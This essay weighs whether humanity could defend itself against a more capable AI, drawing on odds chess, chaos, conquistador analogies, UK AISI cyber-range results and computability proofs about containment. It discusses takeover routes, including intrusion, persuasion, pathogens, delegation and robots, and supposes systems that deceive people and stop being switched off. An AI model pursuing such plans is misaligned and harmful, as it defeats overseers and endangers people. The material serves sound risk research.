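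Chess also makes skill look less powerful than it is, because nobody can invent a new move. However strong Leela becomes, it cannot build another rook or take control of its opponent's bishop. Both players know what a knight can do, so Kaufman can estimate that a missing knight makes a fair game at long time controls against a grandmaster rated about 2600. In the real world, a more capable party might find a weapon or manoeuvre that its opponents had never thought of, which would make their estimate of their own head start worthless. Odds chess cannot test this part of the defencelessness argument.

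Practice also complicates the comparison. Benjamin had played a huge number of games against the odds programs before his match, and Xiong lost on his first day at the challenge before he came out ahead. Humanity could practise only on earlier and weaker AI systems. But Leela benefited from practice too, since the odds programs had played over a million games by December 2025 and Kaufman regularly removes openings that have done badly against people. An AI system trying to take power for the first time would have no such record to learn from, unless it could rehearse in simulation.

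Chess provides good evidence that skill and resources can substitute for each other, but very little evidence of how much of one would make up for a lack of the other in a struggle over power stations and governments.

### Where extra skill stops helping

In noughts and crosses, a child who has learned the game can force a draw against any opponent, so nobody can have an 800-point lead over that child. AI Impacts applies the same idea to the risk from AI. A superintelligence would have little room to outdo people if they were already near the ceiling on many important skills, perhaps with the help of specialised software, but people far below the ceiling would be at a serious disadvantage. AI Impacts credits Barak and Edelman with an argument for the more optimistic view.

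MIRI thinks the upper limit on skill is far above the human level. Its example is the board game Go, in which the program AlphaGo Zero went from no skill to outplaying every human in three days. The best human players turned out not to be close to perfect, even though people had studied the game intensively. MIRI adds that the human brain did not evolve to do science and that other designs have had little time to evolve. This is decent evidence that human skill leaves room for improvement at tasks with quick, clear feedback, but weaker evidence about politics or war.

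Physics limits how well some tasks can be done. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until they dominate the outcome. The weather is chaotic, and nobody can forecast it in detail more than about two weeks ahead. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, worked through the example of pinball for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. Each time the ball hits one of the round disks on the table, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After twelve bounces, the uncertainty has grown by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, so an error the width of an atom has become as wide as a disk.

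Better measurement therefore helps very little. Someone who located the ball to a tenth of a millimetre would lose track of it after three or four bounces. Locating it a million times more precisely, to the width of an atom, would let them follow it for only eight or nine more. At still smaller scales, heat and quantum effects add uncertainty that no measurement can remove (AI Impacts, *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*), so the limit holds for a mind of any intelligence.

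Critics accept the physics but doubt that it protects anyone. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence*, a direct reply to this line of argument, maintains that a superintelligence could outsmart humanity and take over despite its limits. The most likely reason, given by a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, is that a capable system would choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable events. Another commenter, under *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, argued that the more someone can control events, the less they need long-range forecasts. Good pinball players, for example, keep the ball in play for a long time without predicting twelve bounces, because they watch it and use the flippers.

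The critics are right that unpredictability does not stop a system from getting its way. But the system would have to keep observing, intervening and correcting its plan, which gives people more chances to notice and interfere than a plan worked out in full beforehand, which can stay hidden until the last moment. Chaos also limits human forecasts, so it gives people no relative advantage in prediction. It does rule out the opponent in some popular versions of the argument, who has foreseen every possible response.

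### Plans with many steps

Taking control of the world would presumably require a system to do many things in succession. If a plan has ten necessary steps and each succeeds independently with the same probability, the chance that the whole plan works is that probability multiplied by itself ten times:

- at 95% a step, 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60
- at 99% a step, 0.99^10 ≈ 0.90

A planner who succeeds at each step 95% of the time would still fail at a ten-step plan about 40% of the time, if every step has to work. This is one reason to doubt that great ability guarantees victory. But a modest improvement in reliability matters, since raising it to 99% a step would cut the chance of overall failure to about 10%.

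Sceptics have used similar reasoning about the case for AI risk as a whole. They say that many conditions must hold before AI becomes an existential danger, and that if any one fails, there is no catastrophe. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) call this incorrect in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a critical survey of such views. They argue that AI already does harm, that the danger grows with sophistication, and that even a benign system could cause a disaster in the wrong hands. These points show that AI can do harm without every condition holding, but the sceptics were talking about extinction, and an argument for extinction that depends on every condition still fails if one of them is false.

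The steps of a real plan are seldom all necessary. A system that failed to raise money in one way could try another. If each step in the ten-step plan allowed one retry with the same 95% chance of success, the chance of getting through a step would rise to 1 − 0.05² = 99.75%, and the chance of completing the plan would rise to about 98%. The plan's chance of success therefore depends heavily on whether the system is free to try again after a failed step.

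### Many attempts

An AI system can also retry the whole attempt to seize control, and on this view humanity loses if even one attempt succeeds. Suppose that each attempt has only a 5% chance of working, and that fifty independent attempts take place over the years. The chance that all fifty fail is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92%.

The calculation treats the fiftieth attempt as if nobody had noticed the other forty-nine. In practice people who detect a failed attempt can shut the system down, repair the weakness it used and watch similar systems more closely. Suppose, to take the simplest case, that detecting one failure is enough to prevent all later attempts:

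| Chance of detecting each failed attempt | Chance that any of up to fifty attempts succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 92% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 100% | 5% |

Even a one-in-ten chance of noticing each failure cuts the total risk by more than half. But this assumes that developers stop for good once they notice a failure, which is optimistic. Companies have commercial reasons to carry on and may do much less. OpenAI, for example, halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August 2026 and then resumed under tighter controls.

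It is also doubtful that the attempts are independent, and dropping that assumption could raise or lower the estimate. If one defence stops all fifty attempts for the same reason, the later ones add little risk. But if new systems learn from the failures of old ones, or if each generation is more capable than the last, the chance of success will not stay at 5%. A low risk per attempt is not enough to keep people safe. They also have to find out about failures and act on them before the next attempt.

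### Gorillas, chimpanzees and conquistadors

No one has observed a contest between humanity and a superintelligence, so writers turn to other contests between unequal parties. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends largely on what people decide to do with forests, even though no one declared war on them. Asked in September 2026 how a superintelligence could kill everyone, Stuart Russell told AFP that chimpanzees would probably not give all the right answers if asked how humans could wipe them out. The interview appeared in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*.

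The comparison with chimpanzees supports the idea that, across a wide enough gap, the weaker side may not understand what is happening to it and can lose everything as a side effect of somebody else's project. But it assumes that AI would relate to people as people relate to chimpanzees, which a proponent of the argument has to establish. Chimpanzees didn't make humans, and they couldn't inspect human brains, choose what humans learned or decide whether there should be more humans. People can at least try to do all of these things with AI. They have also been discussing a contest with AI since Turing, while chimpanzees never knew they were in one with humans.

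Conquests of people by other people avoid some of these difficulties because the capability gap was far smaller. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argued in 2020 that the early sixteenth century offers three precedents for an AI takeover. Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec empire and Francisco Pizarro the Inca empire, each starting with a few hundred soldiers, while Afonso de Albuquerque seized key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal with about a thousand. Kokotajlo thought a moderate lead in technology, together with greater skill in strategy and diplomacy, had been enough. He used these cases to argue that an AI system could take over without first having more power than the rest of the world combined.

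The main objection was that disease explains the conquests better than Spanish cunning does, since smallpox and other Old World infections devastated the American populations. Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success, and that even losing 90% of its people could not explain how an empire fell to a force a tiny fraction of its size. His critics answered that a society that loses nine people in ten keeps less than a tenth of its strength, because its chain of command collapses. Afonso's case is complicated by the unusual quality of Portuguese ships and by the monsoon winds, which made other traders' movements predictable. After reading several histories, Kokotajlo reported in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that his overall opinion had not changed.

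The conquerors' reliance on allies matters more for the defencelessness argument. About 98% of Cortés's army consisted of local allies, many of them from peoples with grievances against the Aztecs. The conquest was therefore less a victory by a few hundred clever men over millions, but it also shows how a small party can acquire the resources it lacks. An AI system might do something similar by taking sides in human quarrels. The surviving evidence of Spanish skill also needs some discounting. Gardiner's *The Aztec Empire*, a student history paper, notes that the Spanish accounts portrayed the conquest as a just war and the local people as childlike. Writers with those aims had reason to exaggerate how easily they outwitted their opponents.

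The weaker side sometimes adapted. Inca forces won some open battles once they had experience of fighting cavalry, though by then they had lost too much to recover. In the 1850s Japan faced Western powers with far better weapons, but it modernised its army and economy without being conquered. Time to learn made up for part of the gap, as Benjamin's extra hour on the clock did. The conquests refute the claim that a takeover would require overwhelming power at the start, but they do not show that a more capable party usually wins, because Kokotajlo chose conquests that succeeded and nobody has counted the failures.

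### Predicting who wins without predicting how

Proponents often say they do not need to describe how a superintelligence would defeat humanity. An amateur playing the best chess engine can be sure of losing without knowing which moves the engine will play. The amateur couldn't predict every move without being able to play as well as the engine. On this view, people can't be expected to describe the exact method of a takeover, because only a stronger mind would find it.

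This reasoning is sound for an ordinary game of chess, where thousands of earlier games support the prediction. It is much less reliable when the sides start with unequal resources. When the Benjamin match was announced, Kaufman knew the engine's strength, the handicap and the time limit as well as anyone, but still wrote that the result was hard to predict. Nakamura, one of the strongest players in the world, misjudged the value of a rook. If experts could not foresee how skill and material would balance in a game with fixed rules, we need more evidence than one side being cleverer to be confident about that balance in the real world.

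Sceptics add that the claim is hard to test. If someone explains why one route to catastrophe would fail, a proponent can always answer that a superintelligence would find another. Numerical forecasts have drawn similar criticism. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, puts the risk that AI kills everyone in the next decade at more than 10%. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told AFP that percentages of this kind are "absolutely unscientific".

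Proponents sometimes name specific routes by which an AGI could defeat humans. In the Prothom Alo interview, Russell suggested that a future system might use robots to make and spread new pathogens, or provoke a nuclear war by deceiving people and breaking into early-warning systems. He stressed that current systems do not pose this danger. Biologists and military planners can estimate how difficult each route would be. If they found that all the known routes were nearly impossible, that should lower estimates of the risk, though not to zero.

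Part of the general claim is also testable. Researchers can set AI systems against people in controlled contests with realistic rules, give the people a known advantage in numbers, time or access, and measure how large it must be for them to match the AI. Kaufman and his colleagues have done this for chess. Premise (2) would gain the kind of support it now lacks if people needed larger and larger advantages as the systems improved, in a range of contests closer to real conflict than chess.

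## How cognitive ability becomes power in the world

A chess player can win just by choosing better moves, because the pieces go wherever the player puts them. A general with an excellent plan still needs soldiers who obey, fuel that arrives on time and an enemy who has not guessed the plan. The usual argument for AI risk leaves out this difference. In Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction, the last step is an inference from the ways a superintelligence would out-think people, including planning, memory, speed and persuasion, to the conclusion that people could hardly regain control. Premise (2), that a party cannot defend itself against a more capable one, involves the same jump from thinking better to being stronger.

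### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment and distinguish it from capability. Their evidence is that people today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors but have gained the knowledge and tools to alter the planet's climate.

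Narayanan and Kapoor describe the danger from AI as a chain in which growing capability leads to power and power leads to loss of control. They accept that capability will probably keep increasing indefinitely. Writers who expect superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can stop capable systems from acquiring power, so they work on giving powerful systems harmless goals. Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of that approach and want to keep capable systems from acquiring power in the first place.

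History supports the distinction but is less comforting than they suggest. People became powerful through tools, which they developed by thinking, experimenting and teaching one another. A system that was good at inventing things could gain power the same way. This took humans many thousands of years. How long it would take a machine depends on how much of that time humans spent thinking.

Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who use AI. They concede that chess is an exception, since a human partner can hardly do better than accept the engine's moves, but they expect few real-world tasks to be like chess. Their claim assumes that the AI helping people works in their interest, while the defencelessness argument concerns a case where at least one very capable system does not.

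The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws a similar distinction in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). He points out that if intelligence meant the ability to achieve one's goals in many domains, Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. Physicists, despite their intelligence, don't run the world. A president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate and cooperate with it, and training a model to write excellent code does little to earn that kind of cooperation.

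One of Patel's own examples weakens the reassurance. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Groups seem to turn intelligence into power more reliably than individuals do, and AI systems can run in very large groups, such as the 300 million copies in Karnofsky's calculation. A reader replied to Patel that thousands of nearly identical copies could combine a physicist's understanding with a politician's social skill, which rarely occur together in one person. That reply is convincing only if the copies share a goal.

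Sienicki and Sienicki break power down further. They write a system's effective power as P = F(c, a, r, d, k; η), where the letters stand for:

- c, the cognitive capabilities relevant to the task;
- a, autonomy, or how far the system acts without a person approving each step;
- r, resources such as computing power, money, data and tools;
- d, delegated authority, meaning the decisions it may make on somebody else's behalf;
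- k, its coordination with other systems and people, and how closely their activities depend on one another;
- η, the surroundings, including institutions and controls.

This equation is a checklist. Sienicki and Sienicki say they have not specified F or calibrated it, so nobody can use it to calculate whether doubling c would double a system's power or leave it unchanged. They also don't assume that more of any one factor means more danger, since extra resources might be used for better monitoring. The list is still useful for comparing cases. A model that answers exam questions has the same c as an identical model that approves payments for a bank, but the second has far more r and d.

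The defencelessness argument works only if a system that starts with a great deal of c can acquire the other factors without its owners' consent, or persuade people to hand them over. The routes writers usually propose are breaking into computers, persuading people, doing science, earning money and trust, and building robots.

### Breaking into computers

Hacking into computers is the route best suited to a program, because it requires little more than a network connection and a computer to run on. A successful intrusion could give the program information, money, more computing power and control of whatever the hacked machines operate. Defenders make this harder by fixing vulnerabilities, watching for intruders and keeping the most important systems off the network.

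The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can take over simulated company networks, called "cyber ranges", by themselves. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete a range called The Last Ones. The simulated attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. The model completed the attack in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model averaged 16.

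Harder tests followed. In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results from a newer version of the same model, including the first success on Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) followed in December and covers a network with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

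| Month (2026) | Range | Model | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
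| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At the newer model's price, $10,000 would pay for about sixty runs. The models also formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on earlier ranges. That matters because planning and diagnosing unexpected failures had been among AI systems' weaker abilities.

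The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks, and no human or AI team was responding to alarms. A fault in the range gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was also small and had none of the cloud services most organisations use. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he added that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones. AISI describes the result as a lower bound, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

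AISI also estimates how fast this ability is growing, using shorter tasks that it rates by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of task models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length by about 2.8 and the second by about 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The exact figures deserve little weight, because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more and the newest models complete nearly all of them.

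Sceptics doubt that such results lead to damage. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports their argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks, yet its release caused no cyber catastrophe. This is good evidence that capability does not always bring power, at least while developers maintain safeguards and nobody gives a model a destructive goal. It is weaker evidence about later models. OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, during a test in July 2026, and The Jakarta Post lists recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK department. Engadget reports that an AI-assisted attack disabled some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days.

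An intruder can remotely take over only systems that people have connected to a network. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes this point about nuclear facilities in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Operators keep these facilities off the public internet, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, had to enter on a USB drive. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, concluded that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons because command systems have strict safeguards, according to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*. They warned that this could change if governments built AI into nuclear decision-making or if AI gained unauthorised access.

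An intruder faces fewer obstacles on the ordinary internet. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that swarms of AI agents might be only months away from being able to seize control of the internet through captured machines, and that the damage could run to billions of dollars. Other experts told Gulf News that this is far-fetched because the internet is so fragmented. Even if Amodei is right, the harm he describes is closer to a severe natural disaster than to extinction. To do worse, a system would have to use the captured computers to affect the physical world, which usually means getting people to act.

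### Persuading people

A system that could reliably persuade people would need few resources of its own. It could obtain money, labour, access or official permission from people who already have them, without breaking into anything. It would need only people willing to talk to it, and many millions already talk to AI models.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly when those people work in teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They think skilled people are already near the limit of what is possible at both tasks. They also criticise earlier tests of persuasion because the people being persuaded had little to lose. Some only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others gave up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do voluntarily.

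*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) provides stronger evidence. It found that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for charity. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction rested on the idea that skilled people leave little room for improvement, and this result makes that idea harder to believe. It doesn't refute the prediction, because giving to charity is not clearly against the donor's interest, and asking someone to hand over the keys to a laboratory would be a much bigger request.

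The number of people an AI system can talk to may matter more than how persuasive it is. Suppose one person in 100,000 could be talked into doing something seriously harmful. A human manipulator who approached ten new people a day would need about 27 years on average to meet one. An AI system that held a million conversations a day would meet ten on the first day. But if only one person in a thousand reported a suspicious approach, those million conversations would also produce a thousand reports. The system would have to find susceptible people without revealing what it wanted, and institutions make that harder when they require several people to approve any irreversible action.

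### Science and biology

A system that was much better than people at research could acquire technology its opponents lacked, which would help more than any amount of cleverness with existing tools. MIRI's picture of a nation of scientists working at ten thousand times normal speed relies on this route. How much the speed would help can be worked out with a formula that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If p is the share of a project's time that goes on thinking, and thinking becomes s times faster, then:

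overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If thinking takes up half of a project and becomes ten thousand times faster, the project goes only about twice as fast, because the experiments take as long as before. But a better scientist may also need fewer experiments. If the system needed only a tenth as many, the project would go about twenty times as fast. The disagreement over how much AGI could speed up research is therefore largely about how far good reasoning can replace experiments. The answer probably differs between fields such as mathematics, which needs no laboratory, and biology, which depends on living things that take time to grow.

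Biology gets the most attention because a pathogen, unlike other weapons, can copy itself. Much of the evidence is about how AI can help human beginners. AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that non-experts using AI models are almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

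Carrying out a plan is harder than writing one. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues asked novices to complete a series of laboratory tasks, some with AI help and others with only the internet. Few people in either group completed the whole series, and AI help made no significant difference. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones are considerably more capable, so the result is weak evidence of how much they would help.

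Eric Xing, who teaches machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University and has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, doubts that a clever design would be enough to make a virus. He told Scripps News that making one is like building with Lego without instructions, and that the whole thing collapses unless the sequence, temperature and surroundings are all correct. He says that if this were easy, drug design would be easy too. He also points out that chemical weapons are rare even though blueprints are openly available, because laws and law enforcement control the supplies needed to make them.

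Xing's second point is stronger. Better models may well learn to diagnose failed experiments, just as they have learned to diagnose obstacles in unfamiliar computer networks, but control over materials and equipment can still work when the designer is highly capable. Swoboda and colleagues mention a 2022 demonstration in which a drug-design system generated thousands of potential chemical warfare agents. The demonstration did not require making any of them, which would have taken much longer.

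Proponents have two answers. Thomas Larsen, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, told Scripps News that people already ask AI which experiments to run and that a much smarter system might trick one of them into making and releasing a pathogen. Nate Soares, president of MIRI, suggested that a self-improving system might not need a human helper, because it could use an automated laboratory. Larsen's scenario depends on persuasion, and Soares's on robots that can do delicate work unattended. In RAND's scenario for a biological attack, people still oversee the work and carry it out.

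RAND's researchers nevertheless did not rule out extinction. They examined whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change, but not whether it would try. One of them wrote in Scientific American that this would be very hard, "though not completely out of the realm of possibility". They did not think AI could cause extinction with nuclear weapons.

### Money and delegated decisions

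A system could also gain power lawfully, because people find it useful and hand it their work. Patel thinks this is the most likely route. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else as successful companies ordinarily do, without any single AI outwitting humanity. Such firms would need customers, legal owners and access to banks, but they could gain a growing share of the economy's resources and the authority to decide how to use them.

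People would formally remain in charge, but Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish formal authority from what a system can actually cause, including through its influence over the person who signs off. They add that a human check works only if the reviewer has the information, competence, time and practical freedom to refuse. Time alone can be a serious obstacle. If a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and a proper review takes two minutes, checking them all would require about 42 people working eight-hour days. If a firm employs only two reviewers, most decisions will be approved with very little review.

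Narayanan and Kapoor agree that requiring human approval for every action usually fails, because the reviewer starts approving actions without really checking them, or the company loses business to a less careful competitor. They recommend less demanding controls, such as audits, automatic cut-outs and access limited to what each task requires. They also expect market pressure to help, since badly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be profitable. They cite self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and pulled ahead, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence.

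Car crashes are visible, however, and regulators can usually tell which company was responsible. The comparison is less reassuring when people hand over authority gradually, and each step saves money and nothing obviously goes wrong. A company whose staff have forgotten how to do a job without AI may keep the legal right to take the work back but be unable to do so in practice. This route is slower than the others. It is also harder to test, because a laboratory can simulate a computer network far more easily than an economy. It requires no hostility or secrecy, so people could lose power this way even if every system did exactly what its owner asked.

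### Robots and the need for people

Every AI system runs on hardware that depends on people to operate the power stations, make the chips, repair the cooling and mine the metals. Richards and colleagues, in *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), argued that a superintelligence would therefore need humans. If it killed them, the industry that kept it running would stop, and it would soon stop too. A system intelligent enough to defeat humanity would presumably realize this.

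This is quite a strong argument against sudden extinction in the near future. The power supply would fail first, since an electricity grid would not last long without operators, fuel deliveries or repairs. Chips would wear out more slowly. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year and nobody could replace them, half would be gone in under seven years.

The argument is less reassuring about other outcomes, because a system could need people's work without needing them to be in charge. Most people who run power stations do it for wages, and many would presumably carry on if an AI system were paying them through a company. A system that depended on humans would have reason to keep them alive and working, but also to prevent them from switching it off. Humanity would then survive but might lose influence over its future. The argument also assumes that the system aims to keep running and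 understands what it needs to do so. A less capable system could mistakenly destroy what it depends on.

Soares replies that the dependence would be temporary. He told Scripps News that once robots can build energy infrastructure, factories and more robots, they are "in some sense a new mechanical life form". He thinks people would at some point silently pass the point of no return, after which the machines could stop anyone from turning them off. Extinction could then be a by-product, because systems with the goal of running more computers and no reason to preserve a habitat for humans might transform the world until people couldn't live in it.

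How soon that point might come depends mainly on how fast robots could multiply. If robots built all of their successors, and their number doubled every T years, then after t years there would be:

N(t) = N(0) × 2^(t/T)

The starting number matters much less than the doubling time, as an example with 100,000 robots shows:

| Doubling time | Time to reach one billion robots |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.3 years |
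| 1 year | 13 years |
| 3 years | 40 years |

Starting with a million robots instead would save less than three and a half doublings in each case. Nobody can yet measure T, because robots do not build one another without human help. Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his own dates for selling Optimus, the humanoid robot Tesla is developing, to consumers. A doubling time of a few months would also require mines, chip plants and power stations to grow just as fast. If robots could make 99% of their parts but needed people for the remaining 1%, they would multiply only as fast as people supplied that 1%.

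Optimus's early delays are poor evidence of what much better AI could achieve, since its designers are human. A superintelligence might design simpler robots or run factories far more efficiently. Until the robots were ready, it could employ people to build them. AI's dependence on humans might therefore end through work that people do willingly, for ordinary commercial reasons. But that work would be hard to hide, since a million robots would need factories, land and electricity that satellites and tax inspectors could detect.

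So far, AI systems perform best at computer intrusion and persuasion. They are more persuasive than humans, at least when making modest requests. In intrusion, models do in hours and for a few hundred dollars what would take skilled people much longer, though AISI has not tested them against a team that is actively defending its systems. Neither ability has physical effects unless a machine is already connected or a person agrees to help. Biology and industry still depend on human labor, and obtaining money and authority still requires human consent. For now, a system that set out to take control would have to recruit, pay or deceive a great many people, any of whom could refuse or raise the alarm. It would need fewer people as more robots work without supervision and people stop checking more decisions.

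## Whether a less capable party can contain a more capable one

According to premise (3), humanity could neither contain nor resist AGI. But less capable parties sometimes contain more capable ones. Prisons hold people who are cleverer than their guards, because the guards rely on walls, roll-calls and one another rather than on out-thinking the prisoners. Whether people could contain a more capable AI system depends on whether they have comparable safeguards that work without out-thinking it.

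### Capability and control

Sienicki and Sienicki write the relevant comparison as a subtraction:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI(t) is the ability of AI systems at time t to cause serious consequences. C_control(t) is the combined ability of developers, governments, institutions and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, restrict and interrupt what those systems do. They call the difference, G, the capability–control gap. Like their formula for power, it is shorthand, because no existing scale measures both quantities.

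The gap between machine and human in premise (2) is different. Human intelligence counts towards C_control only as far as it helps people build and run safeguards, and a machine's intelligence counts towards C_AI only as far as the machine can act on it. A brilliant model that can only print answers to mathematics problems may be easier to control than a mediocre program that opens the gates of a dam faster than anyone can intervene. People might therefore be able to control even systems that are more intelligent than they are.

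A single figure for control would also hide individual weaknesses, so Sienicki and Sienicki would assess each way of failing separately. Excellent network security, for example, does not make up for letting a system write to the company's bank without supervision. If a developer changes a system every month but takes three months to assess each change, every finished assessment is three versions out of date. That delay does no harm if the existing restrictions already cover the changes, or if the developer waits for the assessment. A widening gap does not prove that control has failed, because the safeguards may have had plenty of margin, and a constant gap may have been unsafe all along.

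### A proof that containment is impossible

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) argued in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that C_control can never be high enough. Their argument uses computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which questions a computer can answer at all. They assume that programmers have already defined harm precisely, which greatly favours the defenders.

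They treat a superintelligence as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as its input and acts on the result. Containing it requires two functions:

- Harm(R, D) answers "yes" if running R on D would harm humans, and "no" if it would not.
- Control(R, D) blocks the program if Harm answers "yes" and lets it run if Harm answers "no".

The function Harm must give the right answer for every program and every input in a finite time. The proof that no such function exists relies on the halting problem, which is to tell whether a given program will eventually finish or run for ever. Turing showed that no program can solve this problem in every case. If one could, somebody could write a second program that used the first to predict whether it would itself finish, and then did the opposite, making the prediction wrong.

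Alfonseca and colleagues connect harm to halting as follows:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm(T, I), which runs T on I in isolation and, if T finishes, goes on to do something that harms humans.
3. Running T in isolation hurts nobody, so HaltHarm harms humans if T finishes and not otherwise.
4. Ask Harm about HaltHarm. "Yes" means that T finishes, and "no" means that T runs for ever.
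5. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I, which is impossible. So Harm cannot exist, and neither can Control, which depends on it.

To apply this to superintelligence, they assume that such a machine could run any program a computer can run, and that at least one action available to it is harmful.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) builds on this proof with a concrete example. A short program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it ever finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians know of no such number below 4 × 10^18, but they have not proved Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that none exists. Anyone can read and understand every line of the program, but nobody can certify that it is safe until somebody proves the conjecture.

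### What the proof leaves open

The proof does not depend on how intelligent either party is. HaltHarm could run on a cheap laptop, and a superintelligence could not write Harm any more than a person could. If the theorem showed that people cannot contain a superintelligence, it would also show that a superintelligence cannot contain ordinary software. The theorem rules out any test that correctly judges every program, no matter who designs it. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events ending in nuclear war, and that people use their phones anyway. They doubt that this practical confidence would carry over to a superintelligence, because systems that learn are harder to predict. That worry is reasonable, but it comes from experience with machine learning, not from the theorem.

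A guard who lets nothing through needs no calculation and never makes a dangerous mistake. This doesn't count as containment for Alfonseca and colleagues, because their definition also requires the guard to let every harmless program run. Relaxing that requirement makes a great deal possible. Pérez-Acle describes what a gatekeeper needs with three sets of programs:

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

P contains all the programs that the rules permit, O contains those that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit, and A contains those that it does admit. The impossibility applies when O and P are the same, so that the gatekeeper has to admit every safe program. When O is smaller, say because people only need programs of one simple and recognisable form, there may be a list A that a computer can check. Several systems already in use avoid the impossibility by giving something up:

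| Mechanism | What it does | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| eBPF verifier | Admits only those additions to an operating system's core that it can prove safe | Some safe programs |
| Proof-carrying code | Runs only programs that arrive with a checkable proof of safety | Safe programs that nobody has proved safe |
| Ethereum's "gas" budget | Limits how much computing each transaction may use | Longer computations |
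| Runtime monitor | Blocks a forbidden action when a program attempts it | Knowing beforehand whether the program is safe |

A time limit makes the question answerable, because a checker can run the program in isolation for the full hour and see what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right cannot be much faster than this in the worst case. Real computers have finite memories, so in principle a checker could work through every state a program can reach, but in practice there are far too many. Just 300 bits of memory have 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, possible states, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

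Ordinary programs are seldom this hard to check. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe, and tested them for different numbers of steps. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, a 32-step test missed 0.2%, and a 128-step test missed none. But when Pérez-Acle wrote a program specifically to defeat each of eight checkers, only the checker that ran the program for the whole time limit judged it correctly. The other seven were wrong every time.

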